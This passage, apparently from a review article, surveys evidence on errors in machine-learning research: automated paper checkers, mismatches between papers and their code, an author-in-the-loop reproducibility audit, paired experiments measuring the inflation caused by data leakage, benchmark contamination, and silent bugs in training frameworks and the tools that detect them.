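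Bianchi and colleagues judged 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes, about a third, to be substantive. This share is probably higher than in a typical paper, because they picked only papers with at least one potentially substantive flag. They also defined "substantive" broadly, to include anything that might change a result, alter its interpretation or seriously confuse a reader. In one 2020 paper, an invalid step in a proof undermined three of the four main theoretical results. A 2018 paper gave the size of a dataset as 30 million pairs when it was about 0.3 million, which also counted as substantive because it could mislead readers. Bianchi and colleagues say that most of the mistakes they found were minor and left the main conclusions intact.

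To measure recall, the team took five papers its members had co-written, made three copies of each and planted six mistakes in every copy. They ran the checker three times on each copy. On average it found 60% of the 90 planted mistakes, ranging from 54% for cross-references to 67% for mathematics.

If this precision and recall held for all 2,500 papers, the true average would be 4.66 × 0.83 ÷ 0.60, or about 6.5 mistakes per paper. This estimate is rough because planted mistakes may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

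The number of flags per NeurIPS paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Longer appendices do not fully explain the rise, because it also appeared when Bianchi and colleagues checked only the first ten pages of each paper. Papers may have become less accurate, but the precision check covered only 60 papers from all years and venues, too few to show whether the checker was equally reliable across years.

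This provides little evidence about silent bugs, because the checker did not read any code. It might miss even a bad split between training and test data that a paper openly describes, because it was instructed to ignore experimental design.

### Comparing papers with their code

*SCICOQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) collects cases where a paper's code does not match the method the paper describes. The code may do something different, leave out a step, or include an important step that the paper doesn't mention. For example, one paper describes scaling and shifting a network's internal values by learned amounts, but its code first maps both amounts into the range from 0 to 1.

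Baumgärtner and Gurevych started with 10,636 GitHub issues, which are problem reports that users post. They used a small language model to narrow these to 232, read those, and kept 59. They kept another 65 from 171 reports by researchers who had tried to reproduce published work. Two large models then checked every case against the paper and code, and Baumgärtner and Gurevych settled any disagreements. This left 92 discrepancies from 72 papers.

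They deliberately left out ordinary bugs and differences that a user can remove by changing a setting, so a discrepancy in their sense does not mean that the reported score is wrong. If the released code produced the score, the score is real but belongs to a slightly different method. That could still undermine a paper that credits its improvement to the method as described. In some cases the code is someone else's reimplementation, so the discrepancy may not have affected the original experiment.

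Baumgärtner and Gurevych tested 22 language models, the best of which found 46.7% of the 92 discrepancies. For 20 papers, they also checked by hand the reports from three models that did not match a known discrepancy. Between 67% and 94% of these reports were correct, depending on the model. After adding the confirmed reports to the known cases and removing minor ones, they had 129 discrepancies, or more than six per paper. Users and reproduction teams had evidently reported only a fraction of them.

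Detection has improved since then. *Dude* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses several agents, language models that can search files and use other tools. Some start from a paper's claims and look for the matching code, while others start from the code and look for a description in the paper. The second approach helps with steps that the paper never mentions, which are hardest for single models to detect. The system found 80.4% of the 92 discrepancies with 93.7% precision. In 20 recent conference papers, it reported 45 valid discrepancies and three invalid ones.

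That is just over two valid discrepancies per paper, compared with more than six in the earlier check. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the teams chose different papers and used different methods to find discrepancies and filter out trivial ones.

Li, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ReproRepo*, used GitHub issues on a larger scale. They began with 12,686 papers accepted at NeurIPS in 2022 and 2024 and at ICLR in 2026, and used a language model to pick out issues about reproducing a paper's results. They found 7,553 such issues, which concerned 1,149 of the papers (9%).

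The issues fall into four types. Two are crashes, either immediately or later in a run. A "silent wrong number" means that the code finishes but its results disagree with the paper. The most common type is a "silent wrong setup", where the released files or settings do not match what the paper used. It accounts for 52% to 59% of issues, depending on the conference. This category is much broader than silent bugs because it includes files that are missing from the release but may have worked on the original researchers' computers.

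The 9% is the share of papers with a reported problem, not an error rate. A problem appears in the data only if the code is on GitHub, someone tries to use it and that person reports what went wrong. At NeurIPS in 2022, 54% of papers in the datasets and benchmarks track had a reported problem, compared with 9% in the main track. One likely reason is that more people use the code from papers meant to provide a dataset. Code with no reported problems can also be faulty. An agent examined three repositories with no reported issues and produced 18 findings, 14 of which were fully supported by a manual check.

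Li and colleagues also tested whether agents could predict the reported problems by reading the paper and code without running anything. On the ICLR papers, the best agent found something related to at least one reported problem in about 90% of papers, but exactly identified only 25% of the individual problems. It did worse on wrong numbers and late crashes, which often show up only when the code runs.

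Li and colleagues assessed precision only indirectly. They checked whether agents still reported a problem after someone had fixed it, which happened in at most 3.5% of cases. They also examined 89 findings that the best agent had ranked first but that matched no user's report. All 89 had some supporting evidence, but most concerned documentation, software versions or missing files. Only three were conflicts between the paper's experimental procedure and the code's.

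### An audit with replies from authors

Authors can often explain why their code appears to be wrong. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) describes an audit that let them do so. It covered 36 papers accepted at the STAI-X 2026 conference, with a total of 133 experimental tables and figures. The conference would not publish a paper until its authors had resolved any problems.

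Authors first filled in a checklist for each table or figure, listing the command that produces it, the expected output and any parts that outsiders cannot reproduce. An agent then spent up to 30 minutes checking the code and, where possible, running it. A second agent reviewed the evidence. A human reviewer had to approve every complaint before the authors received it.

The agent produced output for 48 of the 133 items and failed on the other 85. Of those failures, 68 required no action from the authors, for example because a full run would take too long or the data were private. The other 17 did require action, as did three of the 48 successful runs, whose output was incomplete or disagreed with the paper. These 20 issues were spread over ten papers. Fourteen involved missing code, including nine from a single paper.

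All ten teams updated their code, and two also revised their papers. The conference closed all 20 issues, though not always after a full rerun. In six cases, the agent recommended closing the issue after confirming that the team had added the missing code.

The exchange also exposed mistakes by the auditors. In its second round, the agent reported a calculation as missing, but a human reviewer found it elsewhere in the code and withdrew the complaint. Dong and colleagues mention a similar case from a project to reproduce ICML 2026 papers. The project's organisers had said that a paper's result was wrong, then found that the reproduction had compared running times in different units.

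Relying on authors can cause an audit to miss errors, however. Dong and colleagues repeated the audit of the ten papers three times with the completed checklists and three times with blank ones. The agent requested action in 58% of its assessments with the completed checklists and 72% with the blank ones. Some of the extra requests were probably unnecessary, but at least one was warranted. One paper's checklist included an instruction to build a table from saved results, and in all three runs with that checklist the agent did so without looking further. In a run with a blank checklist, the agent traced the numbers back to the code that generated the data and found that the code's threshold differed from the paper's.

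### Errors and wrong conclusions

The share of papers with a problem falls steeply when the definition of a problem becomes stricter, even within the same audit:

| Audit | Papers with any problem | Papers with a potentially more serious problem |
|---|---|---|
| Samsonau, first sample | 24 of 32 (75%) had a confirmed finding | At most 5 of 32 (16%) had a confirmed critical finding |
| Bianchi and colleagues | 2,481 of 2,500 (99%) had a flag | About 680 of 2,500 (27%) had a potentially substantive flag |
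| Dong and colleagues | 10 of 36 (28%) had an approved issue | At most 3 of 36 (8%) had code that ran but gave incomplete or mismatched output |

The rates in the middle column are very high partly because a paper contains so many formulas, numbers and statements that even careful authors are likely to get one wrong. If mistakes occurred independently at an average of 4.66 per paper, e^(−4.66), or 0.9%, of papers would have none. Bianchi and colleagues' checker found none in 0.8% of papers, so their 99% rate adds little information beyond the average.

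By the same arithmetic, if one mistake in 100 overturned a paper's conclusion, about 5% of papers would have a wrong conclusion for this reason. If one in 20 did, about 21% would. None of these audits measured what share of mistakes are that serious.

An error can change a paper's conclusion only if it has a large enough effect on a result the paper relies on. A bug in a function that the experiment never called has no effect. The seeding fault affects training but may barely change the score.

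The direct way to test whether an error changes a paper's conclusions is to correct it and rerun the analysis, as Kapoor and Narayanan did for the four civil-war papers with leakage. This takes much more work than flagging a suspicious line, so the studies that do it cover only a few papers, while audits of thousands of papers count errors without testing the conclusions.

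## Experiments that add leakage on purpose and measure its effect

Researchers can measure a leak's effect by adding it to a correct experiment and seeing how much the score changes. The effect ranges from nothing noticeable, when a programmer rescales the data before splitting it, to more than 50 percentage points of accuracy, when the same people appear in both the training and test sets.

### The paired design

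In a paired experiment, the researcher runs a correct procedure and a leaky one on the same data, with the same split, model type and seed. The leaky procedure contains a single deliberate mistake. If the score is AUC, inflation is AUC(leaky) − AUC(correct). When the mistake is in the split itself, the splits differ but everything else stays the same.

Without pairing, other differences can hide the effect. *Does the Quantum Layer Help?*, a 2026 study of models that classify brain tumours from MRI scans, corrects an estimate made without pairing. The researchers had first compared accuracy on test images that had leaked into the training set with accuracy on those that had not, and estimated that leakage added less than half a percentage point. But the two groups of images came from different sources, and the search for duplicates had missed some. When the researchers retrained the same models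 on the same images without the leak, most lost between 3 and 8 points. Accuracy on images that had no link to the training set barely changed on average, which suggests that removing the leak caused the losses.

### Results from 2,047 datasets

Simon Roth's *Which Leakage Types Matter?* reports the largest set of paired experiments, which used 2,047 datasets. Each dataset is a public table with one row per case and a yes-or-no label, and the median one has 1,901 rows and 18 features. Most of the experiments used five-fold cross-validation with logistic regression or a random forest. As a control, Roth compared correct runs that differed only in their random seeds. The random forest's AUC typically varied by about 0.003 between these runs, so smaller effects may be due to chance.

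| Mistake | Average change in AUC |
|---|---|
| Scaling features using all the data | 0.000 |
| Stopping training early according to the test score | +0.008 |
| Copying 10% of test rows into training (flexible models) | +0.013 to +0.026 |
| Target encoding using all the data | +0.021 |
| Ignoring time order (14 datasets with real dates) | +0.023 |
| Choosing the best of ten models by test score | +0.040 |
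| Reporting the best of ten seeds | +0.045 |

Scaling has so little effect because a mean computed from 1,901 rows hardly changes when the programmer leaves out the 380 in the test set. Scaling also doesn't use the labels. Roth puts the effect of all such steps, including grouping values into bins and compressing many features into a few, at 0.005 AUC or less. One result slightly exceeds that limit: a chain of three leaky steps lowered AUC by 0.007, making the model look worse.

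The figure of 0.040 for choosing models needs more caution. Roth drew ten configurations at random from a pool of 19 and kept the one with the highest test score, while the correct procedure picked one configuration at random. Some of the 0.040 is therefore a real improvement that a researcher could also have obtained by using cross-validation inside the training set. Roth estimates that luck accounts for about 90% of the effect in a dataset of median size but only 10% at 10,000 rows.

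With a single configuration there is nothing to choose between, so the two procedures should get the same score on average, but the leaky one scored 0.021 lower. Roth attributes this to noise, but noise should cancel out over 2,047 datasets. The procedures probably differed in some other way, so 0.040 is only a rough estimate of the leakage's effect. An experiment on choosing between whole algorithms has a similar problem, because inflation was 0.013 whether there were eleven candidates or one.

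The best-of-ten-seeds figure also varies between experiments. It was 0.045 in one experiment, but in another it was 0.016 for random forests and zero for logistic regression, which gives the same model with every seed.

In early stopping, a researcher training a model in rounds tracks its score on held-out data and stops training when the score no longer improves. Using the test set as the held-out data added 0.008 to AUC, which rose in 76% of datasets.

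Duplicates had a larger effect on models that can fit individual cases more closely. The effect was small for logistic regression and largest for unrestricted decision trees, which can fit every training case exactly. When Roth duplicated 30% of the rows, the trees gained 0.064 more than logistic regression did.

Roth measured the effect of time order by comparing tests on later rows with tests on randomly chosen rows, keeping the training sets the same size. As a check, Roth made the same comparison on 92 datasets of currency prices, where past prices should not help predict later ones, and found almost no difference. The average effect of +0.023 comes from only 14 other datasets, eight of which showed a positive effect. For credit-card fraud, the effect was 0.12 on a sample of 20,000 rows but 0.013 on the full data.

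Roth also combined four leaks. Their combined effect was smaller than the sum of their separate effects in 92% of datasets, so adding up the figures in the table would usually overestimate a paper's inflation. In the median dataset, the combined effect was 3% of that sum, less than the largest of the four leaks should produce alone. This is hard to explain, and suggests that the leaks interfered with one another.

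Roth set aside half of the datasets to check findings from the other half, and every effect that could be tested appeared again. Some doubt remains because Roth worked alone, has not released the raw results, and develops software that prevents these leaks, though the experiments did not use it. The datasets are also mostly tidy academic ones, and the study did not cover neural networks.

### Sample size

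Selection effects should shrink as datasets grow, because they come partly from luck. The chance part of a score is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of test cases, so quadrupling the test cases halves both the chance part and the luckiest model's advantage. In the earlier example of 20 equally good models, the best score would fall from about 79% on 100 test cases to about 74% on 400.

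Roth checked this by drawing samples of different sizes from the larger datasets:

| Rows | Best of ten seeds | Best of ten models | Copying rare cases before splitting | Scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | +0.137 | +0.115 | +0.247 | +0.005 |
| 200 | +0.084 | +0.068 | +0.177 | +0.002 |
| 1,000 | +0.056 | +0.048 | +0.079 | +0.001 |
| 2,000 | +0.059 | +0.053 | +0.069 | +0.001 |
| 5,000 | +0.007 | +0.036 | not tested | 0.000 |
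| 10,000 | +0.005 | +0.039 | not tested | 0.000 |

The seed effect shrinks, but not at the predicted rate. Between 50 and 2,000 rows it should have fallen to about a sixth of its size, but it fell only to somewhat less than half. Between 2,000 and 5,000 rows it should have fallen from 0.059 to about 0.037, but it almost disappeared. The sudden drop may have occurred because the last two rows of the table cover only the 152 datasets with at least 10,000 rows, while the other rows of the table cover 239 datasets. The effect of choosing between models levels off near 0.04 because some of the models really are better than others.

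Copying rare cases before splitting has the largest effect in the table. At 50 rows, an AUC of 0.65 could look like 0.90.

### Target encoding

In *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, Sharma (2026) compared five leaks on eight datasets, two of them synthetic. Using three types of model and five random splits for each dataset gave 600 paired comparisons. Inflation here is measured in AUC points, where one point is 0.01.

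| Leak | Average inflation (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Target encoding using all the data | +2.42 | 0.62 to 4.89 |
| Feature selection using all the data | +1.93 | 0.63 to 3.39 |
| Copying 20% of test cases into training | +1.52 | 0.40 to 2.80 |
| Scaling using all the data | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
| Filling gaps with medians of all the data | −0.11 | −0.28 to 0.02 |

Sharma's results agree with Roth's on scaling and are close on target encoding (2.4 points against Roth's 2.1). Sharma also worked alone, and used far fewer datasets, only eight. On four of them, a correct model already had an AUC above 0.98, which left little room for inflation. One dataset, a survey about extramarital affairs, accounted for half of the average inflation from target encoding, with 9.79 points against an average of 1.36 for the other seven.

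Target encoding replaces a category with the average label of the cases in it. A hospital's name, for example, becomes the share of its patients who have a disease. Suppose a hospital has four patients in the training set, two of whom have the disease, and one patient in the test set. A correct program uses only the training patients and gives the hospital a value of 0.5. A leaky program uses all five patients, so the value is 0.6 if the test patient has the disease and 0.4 if not.

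The test patient's own label has therefore moved the feature by 1/5, or by 1/c in a category of c cases. The training patients' labels enter their own features in the same way, so the model learns to associate higher values with the disease. It then applies that association to test patients, whose features also contain their own labels.

To isolate the effect, Sharma assigned cases to categories at random, so that a correct model could learn nothing from them, and varied the size of the categories. These are the results for logistic regression:

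| Cases per category (c) | Weight of a case's own label (1/c) | Inflation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 5.87 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 2.87 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 1.24 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.84 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.61 |

The weight is 25 times smaller in the largest categories than in the smallest, but inflation is only about 10 times smaller. This is probably because averages over larger categories vary less by chance, so a small shift from one label stands out more. Sharma's program also pulled each category's average towards the overall average, which weakens the leak most in small categories.

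The effect can be far larger when a feature reveals more about the label. *bioLeak* (2026), a software package for finding leakage, includes an example in which each person has several rows of data. The leaky feature is the share of a person's rows that have a positive label. The split keeps each person's rows together, so for people in the test set this feature is computed entirely from test labels. Adding the feature raises AUC from 0.54 to 0.92.

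### Feature selection with few and many features

Roth found that selecting features before splitting the data added only 0.001 to AUC, or 0.1 points, on 72 ordinary datasets with fewer features than rows, while Sharma found an increase of 1.93 points. The difference comes from the number of useless features available to select.

Sharma added between 150 and 300 columns of random noise to each dataset, then kept the 25 features most strongly related to the label. With that many noise columns, some will match the labels by chance, as in the earlier simulation with 5,000 random predictors. Few features match by chance in ordinary datasets with 18 features and nearly 2,000 rows. When Roth looked at 49 datasets with more than one feature for every ten rows, inflation averaged 0.018, close to Sharma's figure, and reached 0.10 where there were about as many features as rows.

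The effect of leakage also depends on the number of rows. Leaky selection added only 0.35 points on Sharma's largest dataset, which had 6,366 rows. The largest gains, of about five points, were on datasets with 150 and 250 rows.

Racz and Csukly surveyed papers on schizophrenia detection and also ran their own experiments on brain recordings from three public datasets of 28 to 84 people. Selecting features on all the data made a negligible difference when they cut the recordings into many short segments, but it added between 7 and 10 percentage points of accuracy when they averaged the segments to give one row per person. For the averaged data they also used a different model and kept fewer features, so the smaller number of rows may not explain the whole change.

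### Weak signals in brain data

Leaks distort results most when the data contain little real information about what is being predicted. Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, before Roth and Sharma made their comparisons. Rosenblatt and colleagues used four collections of brain scans, mostly of children and teenagers, to predict age, scores on a reasoning test and attention problems. They measured performance by r, the correlation between predicted and true values, where 0 means no relationship and 1 is perfect. The table gives results for one collection, with 424 to 605 people depending on what was predicted.

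| | Attention problems | Reasoning | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| r with the correct procedure | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Change from selecting features on all the data | +0.47 | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| Change from repeating 20% of the people | +0.28 | +0.14 | +0.04 |
| Change from splitting up families | +0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Change from adjusting for covariates on all the data | −0.06 | −0.09 | −0.02 |

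Leaky feature selection raised r from 0.01 to 0.48 for predicting attention problems, even though the scans contained no usable information about them. A researcher could easily publish that result as a discovery. Age prediction hardly changed because the real pattern was strong enough for the model to find without leakage. Leaky selection had the least effect on the largest dataset, which included almost 8,000 people.

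Using all the data to remove the influence of covariates such as head movement, sex and age lowered the scores, so a leak can also hide a real effect. Splitting relatives between the training and test sets made little difference, partly because most participants had no relatives in the data. When the team used only twins from the largest dataset, splitting each pair between the two sets raised r by 0.02 to 0.04.

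These averages are a poor guide to any one small study. In samples of 100 people from the largest collection, separating relatives changed r for reasoning by −0.34 to +0.25 in a single round of cross-validation. With 400 people, the range was −0.12 to +0.13.

Rosenblatt and colleagues also describe a prominent 2017 paper that claimed to predict suicidal thoughts in young people from brain scans. Other researchers removed a leak in its feature selection and found that the model had no predictive power. The paper, now retracted, had been cited 254 times.

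### The same person in training and test data

The largest effects in these experiments come from splitting data by recording or image instead of by person, which lets a model score well by recognising individuals.

Racz and Csukly compared the two ways of splitting. The leaky split, which divides segments at random, raised accuracy by 4 to 33 points, depending on the dataset and model. The smallest difference could have been due to chance. In the dataset of 28 people, an ensemble of decision trees scored 97% with the leaky split and 65% with the correct one. The leaky split also added 13 to 29 points to the accuracy of a recent neural network pretrained on large amounts of brain recordings.

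*Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification* (Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues, 2021) had earlier found that leakage added 25 to 55 points to the scores of neural networks that diagnose Alzheimer's or Parkinson's disease from brain scans. Each scan is a stack of flat images, called slices, and neighbouring slices look much alike. Many published studies had divided the slices at random between training and test sets, so similar slices from one person could end up in both. This added 28 to 31 points with 200 people from one Alzheimer's dataset, and 41 to 45 points with 34 people from the same dataset. The correctly tested networks overfitted badly, so better training might have narrowed the gap.

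In another test, the team gave each person a random diagnosis. The networks still scored between 94% and 96% with the leaky split, and about 50% with the correct one. This is the scrambled-label check described earlier. It works here because all of a person's slices kept the same false label, so a network could predict the label by recognising the person. If each slice had received its own random label, the check would not have revealed the leak.

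### Effects on comparisons between models

A leak can help one type of model more than another, as in the civil-war papers. In Sharma's experiments, copying test cases into the training set added 2.55 points to random forests but 0.65 to logistic regression. Leaky feature selection added more to logistic regression (2.51 points) than to random forests (0.74), probably because a forest can ignore many of the useless features. A researcher comparing the two models could reach opposite conclusions depending on which mistake was in the code.

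For language models, the corresponding leak is contamination, where questions from a benchmark appear in the training data. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained small language models from scratch on text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of a mathematics test. Up to ten copies made little difference to the share of problems solved, but at around 100 copies the scores jumped towards the maximum. The gains vanished when the team reworded the problems or changed the numbers, because the models had memorised solutions without learning to do the mathematics. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies, but even the largest had only 344 million adjustable weights, far fewer than leading models.

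Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, used existing results for models that another team had deliberately trained on test questions. They compared the models' accuracy on the original questions with their accuracy on paraphrases. After adjusting for the paraphrases' difficulty, they found that the contaminated models scored about 19 percentage points higher on the originals. Models trained only on the legitimate training questions showed no such advantage.

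They then ranked 47 public models twice, once by their scores on the original questions and once by their scores on the paraphrases. The two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. But when they added the deliberately contaminated models to the ranking for one mathematics benchmark, one fell 17 places and another fell ten when tested on paraphrases. Contamination in the public models was therefore either slight or similar enough across them not to change their order. Those models include Llama 2 and Qwen1.5, which are now old, so the finding may not hold for current ones. Comparing originals with paraphrases also can't detect contamination in a model that trained on the paraphrases, though a second check with newly written questions still gave a correlation of 0.972.

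### What the sizes mean for survey counts

A count of papers with leakage is a poor measure of the damage, because it treats harmless and serious leaks alike. On Princeton University's running list, one 2024 entry counts four mining papers that preprocessed the training and test data together, and another counts three medical papers that had no separate test data. Preprocessing the data together may not have affected the results, but testing on the training data can make them badly wrong. One of Yagis and colleagues' networks scored 100% on its training data and 48% on new people.

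Surveys also combine faults with effects of very different sizes. The review of aortic dissection studies, for example, counted leaky feature selection and leaky filling of missing values together. In Sharma's experiments, leaky feature selection added almost two points, while leaky filling of missing values added nothing.

The same type of leak can have different effects, however. Filling in missing values did no harm in Sharma's experiment, which removed 20% of the values and replaced them with medians that did not depend on the labels, but it did affect the results in the civil-war papers, where far more values were missing and the program used the outcomes to estimate them. Readers of a survey would need to know whether test labels had affected the features, how many features there were for each case, and whether the same people or records appeared in both the training and test sets to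 judge the damage.

Even preprocessing that ignores the labels can bias a cross-validation score when a dataset is small and has many features. In *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing*, Moscovich and Rosset simulated datasets with 100 or 1,000 features and at most 150 training cases, and kept the features that varied most across all the data, including the test cases. A feature chosen this way is more likely to have extreme values in the test cases, so those cases no longer resemble new ones. The bias was sometimes large, and in general such preprocessing can raise or lower the score. In 18 months of the journal *Science*, they also found 20 papers that used cross-validation to test predictive models. Seven had first applied label-free preprocessing to all the data, but one cannot tell from that count alone whether any of the seven reported a wrong score.

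## Bug reports and checks of training software

A machine-learning result can be wrong even when the researcher's own code is correct, because most of the code that runs in an experiment comes from frameworks, which are large shared libraries such as TensorFlow and PyTorch. A silent bug in a framework can affect every experiment that uses the faulty part. Wen and colleagues cite a study of 1,000 fixed bugs in four frameworks, which found that 24.3% of the bugs produced incorrect results without a crash. Most of the evidence about such bugs comes from issue trackers such as GitHub's, and the rest comes from tools that check training runs.

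### Silent bugs in Keras

Tambon and colleagues made the first study devoted to silent bugs in these frameworks. They chose Keras, the part of TensorFlow that many users write their code against, and collected 1,168 closed issues labelled as Keras bugs. Three of them read every issue independently. They kept a bug only if it caused no crash, hang or error message, the developers had confirmed it, someone could reproduce it and a later version fixed it. All three readers accepted 57 issues at once. After discussing the rest and removing duplicates and users' mistakes, they had 77 bugs, which they sorted by effect:

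| Effect | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong calculation | 23 | The reported loss ignores the smaller size of the last batch |
| Wrong parameter setting | 16 | Weights keep changing after the user sets the learning rate to zero |
| Wrong displayed message | 15 | A progress bar prints hundreds of thousands of characters |
| Wrong save or reload | 10 | Accuracy falls from 100% to 50% after reloading |
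| Wrong shape | 6 | A custom layer reports the wrong output dimensions |
| Slow running or high memory use | 4 | Repeated evaluation takes up more and more memory |
| Wrong model structure | 3 | Wrapping a model in another layer creates a duplicate layer |

Many of these bugs would not change a scientific result. The team graded each one on a four-level scale, from faults that affect only the display to faults that change the model's results. At least 19 of the 77 bugs were at the top level, of which 13 were wrong calculations and six were faults in saving or reloading.

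The last-batch bug got the second-lowest grade. A framework processes data in batches, or groups of cases handled together. In the user's example, three cases were split into a batch of two with a mean loss of 10 and a batch of one with a loss of 9. Keras averaged the two batch figures and reported 9.5, but the correct mean over the three cases is (2 × 10 + 1 × 9) ÷ 3, or about 9.67. The bug changed only the displayed loss, because Keras computed the weight updates separately.

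Tambon and colleagues also surveyed developers, emailing 4,187 people and posting the questionnaire on Reddit, and received 103 responses. About 73% of respondents considered silent bugs more problematic than bugs that crash or hang a program, and 54% gave faults in saving and reloading the highest severity score. With so few replies, people who had already had trouble with silent bugs may be overrepresented. Between 28% and 55% of respondents said they had encountered each effect, but they could report only what they had noticed. One wrote of wrong parameter settings, "I may have not noticed it if the model converges anyway".

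### Wrong outputs from PyTorch's compiler

PyTorch includes a compiler, which translates a model into faster code. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that wrong outputs are one of the compiler's most common serious faults. Its bugs ought to be easier to find than most, because the compiled model should give the same output as the original. PyTorch's developers marked 296 bug reports as high priority in the year to April 2025, and 57 of these (just over 19%) concerned wrong outputs from compiled models, one fewer than concerned crashes in the compiler. Because this share covers only reports that developers considered urgent, it is weak evidence of how often a compiled model is wrong.

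The team searched two years of closed issues that mentioned the compiler and narrowed the 2,542 results to 116 confirmed wrong-output bugs with a known cause. The largest group, with 25 bugs, involved operations that overwrite data in memory. If two variables refer to the same data, changing one should change the other, but the compiler sometimes failed to preserve this link.

Another bug involved a model that returns the next number from a list each time it runs. The list was 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, but the compiled model returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5. To save time, the compiler reuses code it has already produced if nothing relevant has changed. It did not check the model's position in the list, so it reused code that was out of date. A test that ran the model only once would have missed the bug.

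Li, Li and colleagues then tried five automatic testing tools on 77 of the bugs, those they could reproduce on ordinary hardware and match to a fix. A tool counted as detecting a bug if one of its tests failed before the fix and passed after it. Together the tools detected 26 of the 77 (33.8%), and the best two detected 12 each. The tools missed all 15 bugs in the stage where the compiler works out which operations a model performs. Four of those 15 needed a special test procedure, such as repeated runs, and most of the others involved kinds of code that the tools rarely generate.

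The team then built its own tool, which uses a language model to alter existing tests so that they resemble past bugs. It found 23 new wrong-output bugs. PyTorch's developers confirmed all of them and marked 14 as high priority.

New finds like these show that bug trackers are incomplete. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* describes a similar search of all of PyTorch, which found 31 unreported silent bugs. About three-quarters had been in the code for more than three years. Comparing the outputs of the same operation on a CPU and a GPU, a common check, would have missed 96% of them. The Keras and compiler studies also excluded unresolved bugs, so their samples favour bugs that developers could diagnose.

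### Falling loss curves and independent references

Training loss can fall throughout a run even when the model was loaded incorrectly. In one case found with *Plumbline*, Amazon's checking system, a program loaded the openly released language model gpt-oss-20b and transposed some of its weight matrices, swapping their rows and columns. The matrices were square, so their shape did not change and no error appeared. The first loss was 17.08, compared with 1.48 for a correct load. The loss then fell because training reduces it from whatever weights it starts with. The run passed the checks on its overall course, which tested whether training was stable but not whether the loss had the right value.

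The 61 problems that Wen and colleagues found came from tests of five language models in September and October 2026, in 13 combinations of model and framework. They fall into seven groups:

| Problem | Total | Silent | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong text or training labels | 12 | 11 | Training skipped the marker that ends a reply, so the model did not learn to stop |
| Layers that fail under some settings | 14 | 6 | Some weights received eight times the correct gradient |
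| Failures at certain text lengths | 9 | 1 | A run with long documents ran out of memory |
| Lost or wrong weight updates | 7 | 4 | Rounding cancelled 92% of the weight changes in a sample |
| Differences after resuming a run | 5 | 5 | The loss differed by up to 3.7% from an uninterrupted run |
| Errors in converting a saved model | 10 | 5 | The transposed matrices in gpt-oss-20b |
| Jobs on several machines that hang or fail to start | 4 | 0 | A run never finished its first step |

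To find silent problems, *Plumbline* compares each part of a run with a reference, a correct answer that does not come from the code under test. For text and labels, the reference is the model's official formatting rules, and the match must be exact. For the model's layers, the comparison works as follows:

1. Take the first few layers of the released model, with their real weights, and a fixed set of texts.
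2. Run one training step in the framework with the settings under test, and record the gradients.
3. Run the same step in the implementation that came with the model, on a CPU and at higher numerical precision.
4. For each group of layers, divide the size of the difference between the two gradients by the size of the reference gradient.
5. Report a fault if the result is more than four times the noise, meaning the differences that rounding and repeated runs produce anyway.

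The margin for error in the last step is narrow. In tests on three models, correct runs differed from the reference by up to 3.44 times the noise, while steps that failed because of a known fault differed by at least 4.35 times the noise.

Comparisons with references were the first checks to find 29 of the 32 silent problems. Checks on whole runs were the first to find 21 problems, only one of which was silent. These counts depend partly on the order of the checks. A more informative figure is that at least 16 of the silent problems were in runs that passed every whole-run check.

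The comparison depends on having a good reference implementation. One of the five models had no suitable one, so the team could not judge its layers. If a framework reuses the reference code, a bug in that code affects both sides and the comparison does not reveal it. The count of 61 problems also does not indicate a typical error rate, because the team was testing new models that few people had trained. Other people had already reported or fixed 34 of the problems.

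*TTrace* looks for bugs in the code that divides the training of large models among many GPUs, which is a common source of silent bugs. It runs one training step on several GPUs and compares the intermediate values with those from a reference run on a single GPU, where the code is simpler. To learn how much difference to expect from rounding, it also runs the single-GPU version on slightly altered inputs. It detected 11 known bugs in Nvidia's training software and three new ones, all of which Nvidia confirmed. It found one bug in 54 seconds, while the loss curves of the correct and faulty programs took 4,000 steps, or 6 hours and 40 minutes, to differ by 3%.

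### Rules learned from correct programs

When there is no reference to compare with, a tool can check whether a run obeys rules that correct runs obey. TrainCheck, which Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) present in *Training with Confidence*, works this way. They illustrate the need for it with BLOOM-176B, a language model that researchers trained in 2022 on 384 GPUs over three and a half months. The researchers divided most of the model's layers among GPUs but kept a full copy of some small layers on each one, and those copies should have stayed identical.

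In one training run, copies of some layers on different GPUs drifted apart because of a bug in DeepSpeed, a library for training on many GPUs. Training programs often limit the size of gradients to keep a run stable, but DeepSpeed applied the limit to these layers on only the first GPU. The loss looked normal, and the model's developers found the bug after ten days, while investigating something else. They spent nine more days merging the copies and limiting the damage. When Jiang and colleagues reproduced the bug in a small model, merging the copies changed the loss on test data by 2.7% after 2,000 steps and 4.7% after 4,000.

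TrainCheck infers rules that always hold in well-written example programs, such as that copies of a layer have equal weights. It also infers when each rule applies, since layers divided among GPUs should differ. It then checks new training runs against the rules. Jiang and colleagues tested it on 20 real silent errors, and it detected 18 within a single training step. *Improving AI models automated tool detects silent errors in deep learning training* (2025), a University of Michigan news summary of the work, reports that existing methods caught two. TrainCheck also found six previously unknown bugs in popular libraries.

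To see where such errors come from, the team collected 88 from trackers, forums and industrial reports. Of these, 32% were in users' own code and another 32% in frameworks. Most of the rest came from mathematical operations, hardware and compilers. The team selected well-documented errors with known causes, so the true proportions could differ.

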